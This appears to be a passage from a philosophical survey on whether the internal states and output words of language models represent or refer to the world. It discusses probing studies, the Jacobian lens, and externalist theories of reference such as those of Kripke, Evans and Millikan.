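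F = G m₁m₂ / r²

To see whether the transformer had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to output the strength of the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the formulas left out distance, including one in which the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A comparison model with access to the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's formula every time.

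A network can predict orbits almost perfectly without having a general grasp of the force that produces them. Some of its states may still be about orbits, because the network might represent their shapes but not the force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found support for this idea in similar models. They first identified a problem with how the original transformer represented coordinates. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and initially gave each bin an unrelated random vector, so neighbouring bins started out no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only about 0.86.

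Liu and colleagues then trained new models directly on the coordinates, adding noise to make the models more stable. When a model could use the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it could use only the last two positions, probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

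There is a simple reason to expect this. If Δt is a short interval of time, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

In these simulations, the acceleration is equivalent to the force. A model that receives only two positions has to calculate the acceleration, or something equivalent, to predict the third position. A model that receives 100 positions can continue the curve instead, and it predicted more accurately in these tests.

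The evidence here comes only from linear probes, so it doesn't show that either model used what the probes found. If both did, two models trained to predict the same orbits would have states with different contents, and good predictions alone wouldn't be enough to tell them apart. Both models learned only from simulated planets, so their states would not refer to Mars or any other real planet, and would represent how a planet moves rather than where a particular planet is.

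### A map or a pattern of words?

Language models at least receive the names of real places. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of two families of models, Llama-2 and Pythia. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that, along certain directions in the activations, the value for an event fell between the values for earlier and later events, and something similar was true of places. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues had found a more modest match for colours, in which words for similar colours produced similar activations.

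Williams, like Shea, holds that a model contains a map of the world only if it exploits the match between its internal structure and the world. He divides this requirement into two questions.

Two questions help decide whether a match between relations inside a network and relations in the world counts as representation. The first is whether later steps in the model respond to the internal relation. A person's neurons might differ slightly in colour, and those differences might happen to match something in her surroundings, but nothing in her brain responds to the colour of a neuron. The second is whether the match helps explain why the system succeeds. Distances between points in the activation space of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

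Williams finds some evidence of the first kind in a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. They found that a language model answered questions about capital cities partly by adding a certain vector to its activations. They took this vector from a question about Poland, for which the answer was Warsaw, and added it while the model processed other countries. The model then tended to output "Beijing" for "China" and "Mogadishu" for "Somalia". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so it can't be the whole mechanism. But the relation between the vectors for a country and its capital seems to affect what the model outputs.

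The second question is harder because language has its own structure, which partly matches the world's. People often mention Lyon and Marseille together, partly because both are in France. A model's activations might look like a map only because they reflect which names tend to occur together. The model would then be using the statistics of the words, and the match with the places would be a side effect.

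Deciding between these possibilities requires knowing what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but that hardly anyone hears about it at first. A model that still outputs "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams thinks a model's task depends on its training, but he allows that a model trained only to predict text might still represent real places as an intermediate step. For example, it might continue an essay by someone who is bad at geography by starting from the correct capitals and then introducing errors.

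He proposes an experiment to test this, using cases where the facts and the statistics differ. For example, "Nigeria" probably occurs more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja", though Abuja is the capital. Researchers could adjust the model's activations to fit either the facts or the statistics more closely, and see which adjustment helps more. An adjustment helps a model trained only on text if it makes the actual next word more probable, and helps a model that people have also trained to be accurate if it produces more true answers.

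The same method would work for the finding about places. London and New York are far apart, but people often mention them together, while two villages on opposite sides of a mountain may be close but rarely appear in the same text. If the model uses a map, moving its activations towards the true distances should help more than moving them towards how often places are mentioned together.

Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, then pushed the activations towards or away from the correct coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at completing sentences that say which country a city is in, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. So the models seem to use the information the probes found. But Williams points out that they didn't try the rival adjustment, based on which names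 occur together. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had learned only from text. Their results therefore answer his first question better than his second.

Even if a model did use a map, the map's structure wouldn't determine which places it was about. A distant planet might have cities in exactly the same arrangement as ours, and the activations would match both planets equally well. If the state that the word "Tokyo" produces is about Tokyo and not its distant counterpart, something else must explain why, presumably the history of the name. The probes therefore provide evidence about how a model arranges places, but they don't explain how any state comes to be about a particular place.

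Text also seems to record some kinds of structure better than others. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of words with those of language models. The models matched people least well on sensorimotor features, such as how closely a concept is connected with smell or bodily movement. This fits the idea that experience or bodily contact contributes something that text leaves out. But the comparison used the models' answers, not their activations, and it concerns how rich their concepts are. A concept that lacks some sensory detail can still be about its object, as when someone born without a sense of smell thinks about roses.

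A robot would make it easier to test whether a model's internal states track the world or only text. Williams mentions SayCan, a system that connects a language model to a robot. If a user has spilled a drink, SayCan can break the job of helping into steps, such as finding a sponge and wiping the table. Researchers could move the sponge without changing the request. If an internal state changed with the sponge's location, and editing that state sent the arm to the wrong place, the statistics of words couldn't explain the result.

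### Words that a model is ready to produce

Most probes can find only what researchers already thought to look for. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a method that doesn't require them to choose a property in advance. They call it the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same point in the text and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts:

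J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

Multiplying a set of activations by J and converting the result into word scores in the usual way gives a list of words that those activations tend to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging is meant to identify the words the model is generally disposed to produce, not just those it is about to output in one context.

The method often finds words that occur in neither the prompt nor the answer. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which the developer invited, describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to calculate 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence. The lens showed 9 and then 7. In another test, the model read a passage in Spanish. When the researchers replaced the vector for "Spanish" with the one for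 "French", the model answered that the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, and named the franc as the old currency. Yet when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

These vectors account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in any layer's activations. Anthropic, which developed the model, reports that when researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently and recall simple facts but did worse at more complex reasoning. Dehaene and colleagues estimate that about 25 are active at once, but many overlap, and together they amount to about six coherent ideas.

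The experiment meets Harding's criterion of use better than the Othello experiment, since a single change affected answers to several different questions. It also produced something like an error, although an experimenter caused it. The basic method is limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues regard it as an approximation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the results on another model whose parameters are public.

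It's less clear what the vectors are about. The researchers identify each one by the word it makes more probable, so a vector for "France" might be about France or only about the word. The change from pesetas to francs doesn't settle this, because texts about France mention francs. Williams's test would also help if researchers could find a question on which the facts about France and the usual associations of its name lead to different answers.

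### From encoding to believing

Chalmers wants to go beyond single concepts to what he calls propositional interpretability, which explains what an AI system does in terms of attitudes, such as belief and desire, towards whole propositions. The ideal would be thought logging, a running record of a system's important attitudes.

A probe for a single concept, such as *cat*, doesn't identify a whole proposition. Suppose a model reads "Ann lives in Peru and Bill lives in Chad". Probes for people and countries might find all four items, but they would find the same four if the sentence put Ann in Chad and Bill in Peru. To identify the proposition, researchers have to know which person goes with which country. Chalmers discusses a method by Feng and colleagues that uses the way models bind such items together. Researchers can also train a probe for one complete proposition, but each proposition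 needs its own probe, so this approach wouldn't reveal a thought that nobody had expected. The Jacobian lens is more open-ended, but its basic form gives only words. If "fake" appears, researchers still have to work out what, if anything, the model represents as fake.

Finding that a model encodes a proposition doesn't show that the model believes it. A model that reads a story in which the moon is made of cheese probably needs to encode that proposition to continue the story, but it might encode it as something the narrator said. To count as a belief, the state would at least have to affect what the model does outside the story, for example when someone asks what a lunar probe would find. This is why Goldstein and Levinstein require stable dispositions to act, as well as internal representations, for belief.

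By this standard, the Othello network is a poor candidate for having beliefs, even if it represents the board. Someone who believes that black holds a corner can use that belief to count black's discs, choose a move or describe the game. The network outputs only moves, and Vafa and colleagues found little sign that what it had learned about boards transferred to other tasks. The vector for "French" had a much wider range of effects.

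The lens may also help show whether the chatbot that plays a member of a flat-earth society treats the role as a role. Gurnee and colleagues report that when Claude plays another character, words such as "fictional" can appear in the lens. This is some evidence that the model does treat the role as a role, although the word could be a response to the style of the prompt. Researchers could check by suppressing the internal state associated with the word and then asking for the quickest flight from Sydney to Santiago. If the model then planned routes on a flat map, the suppressed state had been helping to keep the role separate from its other answers.

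The Spanish passage is a harder case because, after the intervention, some of the model's behaviour fits the belief that the passage is in French and some fits the belief that it is in Spanish. But people can be divided in a similar way. Dehaene and colleagues mention visual illusions that change what people say they see without necessarily changing how they move their hands. Suppose a disc looks larger than it is to someone, but she still opens her fingers to the right width when she reaches for it. We would normally judge what she believes by what she says and how she reasons, not by her grip. By the same standard, the altered model believes that the passage is in French, even though it continues the passage in Spanish.

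## Whether the words of a language model refer

Suppose a chatbot outputs the sentence "Peano was Italian". Whether the sentence is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is a separate question from whether anything inside the model is about him. An encyclopedia contains true sentences about Peano but has no states of its own that are about him, and a rat has states that are about its surroundings but produces no sentences. People debating whether language models understand language often treat the two questions as one. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, separates them by asking about semantic reference (what a word itself refers to) and setting aside speaker's reference (what a person intends to pick out by using the word). He assumes that current models have no mental states, at least in the sense that people do, and argues that many of their words still refer.

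### What the octopus lacks

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form, meaning the marks or sounds of a language, has no way of learning what the language means. They illustrate this with the octopus that taps the castaways' cable, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The octopus has had access only to the form of the messages.
2. Nobody can work out from form alone which things the words stand for.
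3. Anyone who can't connect a word with the thing it stands for doesn't know what the word means.
4. So the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" means.

This conclusion is about the octopus, not its messages. To show that "coconut" refers to nothing when the octopus sends it, one also needs the premise that a word refers only if whoever produces it knows what it means. The argument that language models' words don't refer depends on this premise, which isn't true of people. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. If he had said "There's an elm in the garden", he would still have been talking about elms, and he would have been wrong if the tree was a beech.

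### Borrowed names

Externalists such as Putnam and Saul Kripke hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. On Kripke's account, somebody gives a person or thing a name, other people pick the name up, and each later use refers to that person or thing through the chain of earlier uses. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb can still refer to Einstein.

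Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, retell one of their examples but draw a different conclusion from it. Lucy first hears of Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her maths teacher. Kurt Gödel actually proved it, so she has said something false about Peano, and to do that she must have referred to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model gets the name in much the same way. Its training text consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use", and those histories determine what the words refer to. By this reasoning, the octopus's "coconut" refers to coconuts because the castaways' word did.

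But Kripke also required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person she got it from. If she hears about Napoleon and gives the name to her pet aardvark, her "Napoleon" doesn't refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since many speakers couldn't describe it. It would be more like a general intention to be part of a linguistic community. They admit that they see no clear argument either way about whether models can have even this general intention.

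Koch thinks the intention matters only because it ensures that later uses of a name continue the earlier ones. He argues that a language model's design ensures this instead, because developers build models to apply words as the training texts do. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training doesn't treat the texts as sentences about anything. It uses them only as data on which sequences of words are probable, just as someone could use a shelf of philosophy books as data on how often philosophers write "and".

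The comparison is imperfect, because someone who counts the "and"s doesn't go on to use the word. A model outputs "Peano" where it does because people have written about Peano in certain ways. The objection also relies partly on ChatGPT's outputs about how ChatGPT works, which probably repeat what people have published about language models rather than report on its internal processes.

The continuity that Koch describes can still fail for a particular name. If two historians are called Ann Smith, a model might output a biography with one woman's birthplace and the other's books. The name then leads back to both women and, as with the twins at City Hall, it is unclear whether the name refers to both or to neither.

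### A credit score without an assessor

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, go further than Koch. They think existing externalist theories are too closely modelled on human beings. They argue that once we remove the parts that apply only to humans, meaning and reference don't require intentions or any other attitudes.

In Cappelen and Dever's main example, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her a diagram of ten layers with 128 units each and about 150,000 connections, but this doesn't answer her question. With different training data, the same initial network could have learned to estimate people's political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever look for the answer in the network's causal history. For names, they propose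 that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. If most of what a model has stored under "Peano" comes from Peano, by way of people who wrote about him, then the name denotes him even if much of the information is false.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has only one vector for a name such as "Muhammad", although millions of people have that name. If a famous boxer were the dominant source for that vector, a chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would refer to the boxer. They overlook the model's later layers, which change a name's vector to fit the surrounding words. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the example of "play", which has different representations in "the children play" and "theatrical play". A model could similarly distinguish the boxer from the customer.

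Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that most effects don't represent their causes. This is a better objection, because even if Peano is the main cause of what a model has stored, Cappelen and Dever still have to explain why the stored material is information about him, when the rings in a stump don't represent the seasons that caused them.

### Consumers of names

Jumbly Grindrod, who objected that fine-tuning is too marginal to give a model's states content, thinks a model's sentences can still be meaningful. He doubts that predicting text gives those states any function that involves the world, because a model trained on an invented language whose words stood for nothing could still learn to predict it very well. But he thinks words can have meaning more easily than mental states can, because anyone who uses a word draws on a language that is already meaningful.

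Grindrod borrows one account of how a language model's words can refer from Gareth Evans. Evans distinguished between producers of a name, who deal with its bearer directly and can add information about it, and consumers, who rely on the information already in circulation. Aristotle's friends were producers of his name, and everyone alive today is a consumer. Grindrod suggests that language models are only ever consumers. They depend on people for their connection with the world, but their words can refer to Aristotle as fully as ours do.

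Evans thought a speaker must also intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because many names have several bearers. Grindrod omits this condition and suggests that something else, such as how the conversation continues, could determine which bearer a name refers to.

Evans's account of names raises some difficulty for Grindrod's view. On that account, consumers of a name store information about its bearer. If a model stores the information that Aristotle taught Alexander, it seems to have a state that is about Aristotle, and Grindrod denies that it has such states. He could answer that the model stores the information only as an encyclopedia does, so the content is derived.

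Grindrod's other account comes from Ruth Millikan, who thinks that words and sentence forms survive because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. Statements, for example, survive because they often give hearers true beliefs. A particular statement has this function because of the history that led someone to produce it, whatever is in her mind at the time. An ant's trail that happens to spell out a sentence in the sand has no such history. But a language model outputs "rain" partly because people have used the word for certain purposes, which have left patterns in the training text. Grindrod thinks this separates language models from a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the one before it and so captures very little of why people use words as they do.

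### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject all these accounts. They argue that an expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and other attitudes. They conclude that language models' outputs are meaningless because the models lack those attitudes.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main evidence that intentions are necessary comes from ambiguity. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that she said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though another interpretation was much more natural. Similarly, suppose she says that Malik, who is five and 130 centimetres tall, is quite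 tall. This is true only if she is comparing him with other children his age.

They then extend the argument to every expression. Any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so something has to determine which language's conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. They don't require speakers to be able to state their intentions. For example, Sita has two concepts that go with the word "bat", and she means the animal if her concept of the animal leads her to speak.

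Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models lack even these implicit attitudes. A program splits the text into tokens that may not be words, and "bat" gets the same vector whatever it means. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so they doubt that it can encode the fact that its input is language. Training also rewards a model only for predicting tokens.

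These reasons are weaker than the argument from ambiguity. If later layers distinguish the two kinds of bat, and a state that goes with the animal leads a model to output "bat", that state does much of what Sita's concept does. We can infer little about a network that has learned from text from the fact that the same kind of network could learn about proteins. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that separating two uses of a word isn't the same as representing animals and equipment, which is the vector grounding problem again.

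The argument from ambiguity also has a gap. Sita's case suggests that context can't override a speaker's intention, but context might still settle what a word means when there is no intention to override. If a model outputs "Bats sleep upside down in caves", the rest of the sentence rules out cricket bats.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the externalist point that a speaker, Lucy, can refer to Peano without knowing anything true about him. But they think she does so because a concept she acquired from a website leads her to say his name, and they deny that models have such concepts. A general intention to belong to a linguistic community wouldn't be enough either, since English speakers use "bat" for both the animal and the club, and that intention doesn't settle which one a speaker means.

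They also consider the view that a word's meaning is its role in reasoning. On this view, someone who means *and* by a word is disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer either one from "A and B". A model's outputs might follow the same rules. But an AND gate, an electronic circuit whose output voltage is high exactly when both inputs are high, doesn't mean *and*. They conclude that such a pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B already stand for things that can be true or false.

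If the outputs are meaningless, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to explain why people learn so much from them. They say that users give the outputs an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." The user takes "bat" to mean the animal because the sentence would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false.

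This explains how she chooses an interpretation, but not why the sentence is so often true under that interpretation. If she interpreted ants' trails the same way, she would learn nothing about mammals. The obvious explanation is that people who knew about bats wrote much of the training text, and the model's outputs depend on what they wrote. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this and say that the outputs have meaning only in the way that smoke means fire, which is natural meaning. But natural meaning can't be false, and some outputs look very much like false statements.

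### Designers and photocopiers

The meaning of a model's outputs might also come from people's intentions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* looks for these intentions in the designers. Suppose a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account. When a bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them even though nobody at the bank has either man in mind, because the people who set up the system intended names on the bank's forms to work this way. Similarly, a thermostat's display can be true because its makers designed it to show the temperature. On this view, ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false because its designers built it to produce true and relevant answers. The outputs of an accidental copy of ChatGPT would be neither true nor false, like Swampman's words.

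In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald look mainly to the people who wrote the training text to explain how a model's words could refer. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people already know. Lederman and Mahowald develop this comparison into a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that any meaning their outputs have depends on the meaning of what people wrote.

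In the simplest case, the wind blows a page about Shakespeare into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident, and "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet. But most of what language models output isn't a copy of anything, so Lederman and Mahowald have to explain how a new sentence can inherit its meaning.

One argument compares two programs. The first picks words at random from a large body of text, and each word gets its meaning from the place where the program found it. If the program produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word has a meaning but the sentence doesn't, because only chance put the words together. The second program takes a sentence from a person and replaces each name with another. If it turns the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, even if nobody has ever written it. Although the words come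 from different places, the program reliably keeps the structure that made the original a sentence.

Lederman and Mahowald think a language model's new sentences inherit their intelligibility, along with the meanings of their individual words, from the training text. An expression is intelligible in English if someone could understand it by following the conventions of English. Models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

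Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models respond only to statistical patterns. If the people who wrote the training text had spoken English\*, which has the same sentences as English but with different meanings, the model would have learned the same parameters and produced the same outputs. Its outputs therefore don't depend on what the text means. But a photocopier would also make the same copies of a page in English\*, and those copies would mean whatever the page meant in English\*. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning. A process can therefore preserve meaning without responding to it, and their thought experiment doesn't show that models fail to preserve it.

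### Marion Starlight

New names pose the harder problem for bibliotechnism. Lederman and Mahowald prompted GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person, and give some facts about them. It produced "Marion Starlight" for someone who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this reference from the training text if nobody there used it for him.

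They also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and describes the picture using those names. Suppose it draws a cat, names the left ear "Zib", and outputs "Zib is slightly crooked." The training text can't have referred to this ear, because the ear didn't exist when that text was written.

Kripke's chains don't help here, because a chain has to start with someone who gives a thing its name. Koch explains how a model could continue using a name, but not how it could introduce one, and a model without intentions doesn't seem able to give a person a name. An externalist might reply that the surrounding words, such as "Committee of Public Safety", pick out Robespierre and that the name refers to whoever they pick out, but someone would still need to have given him that name.

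Cappelen and Dever's principle applies more easily to Marion Starlight, since the information associated with the name comes mainly from texts about Robespierre. They would have to extend the principle to cover Zib, because a model can't have received information about this ear in training. Lederman and Mahowald discuss another part of Cappelen and Dever's theory, on which the meaning of a text depends on what readers could come to know from it. This would cover both names, but it seems too broad. If a species of frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" on nights before it rained, English speakers could learn about the weather from the noise, but the frogs wouldn't be speaking English.

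If Evans's distinction is right, a model that names an ear it has just drawn looks more like a producer than a consumer, so Grindrod would have to give up the idea that models are only consumers. Millikan's theory might do better, because the practice of introducing names has a history even though "Zib" does not. Similarly, a bee's dance can direct other bees to flowers that no bee has danced about before, because the system of dances has a history.

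Designers' intentions could be general enough to cover new names. The makers of a precise thermometer intend it to display the right temperature, including temperatures none of them has ever thought about. Lederman and Mahowald reply that one team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another might build an identical model as a chatbot. It would seem odd if only the chatbot's new names referred.

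The user's intentions are another possible source of the name's reference, since she asked for a new name for a real person. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a random process producing the same request by chance. They think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, though nobody intended anything. But on their own account, words that come together by chance don't make a meaningful sentence. Nobody has then asked the model to name anyone, so it's hard to be confident that the name would refer.

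Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't have this problem, because they think that none of the model's words refer to anything. On their view, readers merely pretend that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with a more limited view, that most of a model's output is meaningful but its new names aren't. This view is easier to accept than it sounds, because the user can still use the name to refer. If she then writes "Marion Starlight was a lawyer from Arras", she refers to Robespierre because she intends to.

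Lederman and Mahowald develop most fully the explanation that the model has intentions. If it intended to use the name for Robespierre, the case is no different from a person inventing a nickname. They note that philosophers such as Dennett don't require consciousness for intentions, and they count the new names as some evidence that models have them. The evidence is modest, because Millikan's theory or the user's intentions might explain the same names.

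### Whom did the model choose?

Most of the clues about Marion Starlight also fit Robespierre's ally Louis de Saint-Just, who served on the same committee and went to the guillotine on the same day. If a person had written the clues, we could ask whom she had in mind. But the model might not have settled on anyone. It could have produced each clue because that clue was consistent with the previous ones, as someone playing twenty questions could cheat by giving consistent answers and choosing an object only at the end.

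Researchers could test this by looking for a state linked to the word "Robespierre" before the model outputs any clues. They could then replace it with the state linked to "Marat", the name of another revolutionary, whom Charlotte Corday stabbed in his bath. If the model then described someone who died in a bath, this would show that the state influences whom the model describes. As with the vector for "France", the state might still be only about the name, not the person.

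Whether familiar words refer depends even less on what is inside the model. "Paris is the capital of France" might be true of Paris because of how people have used those words, even if nothing in the model represents the city. Conversely, the Othello network might represent the position of the discs even though it outputs only moves. If the externalists are right, a chatbot that gives the wrong time for the last train has produced a false sentence, whether the model misrepresented the timetable, correctly represented what people usually write about it, or represented nothing at all.
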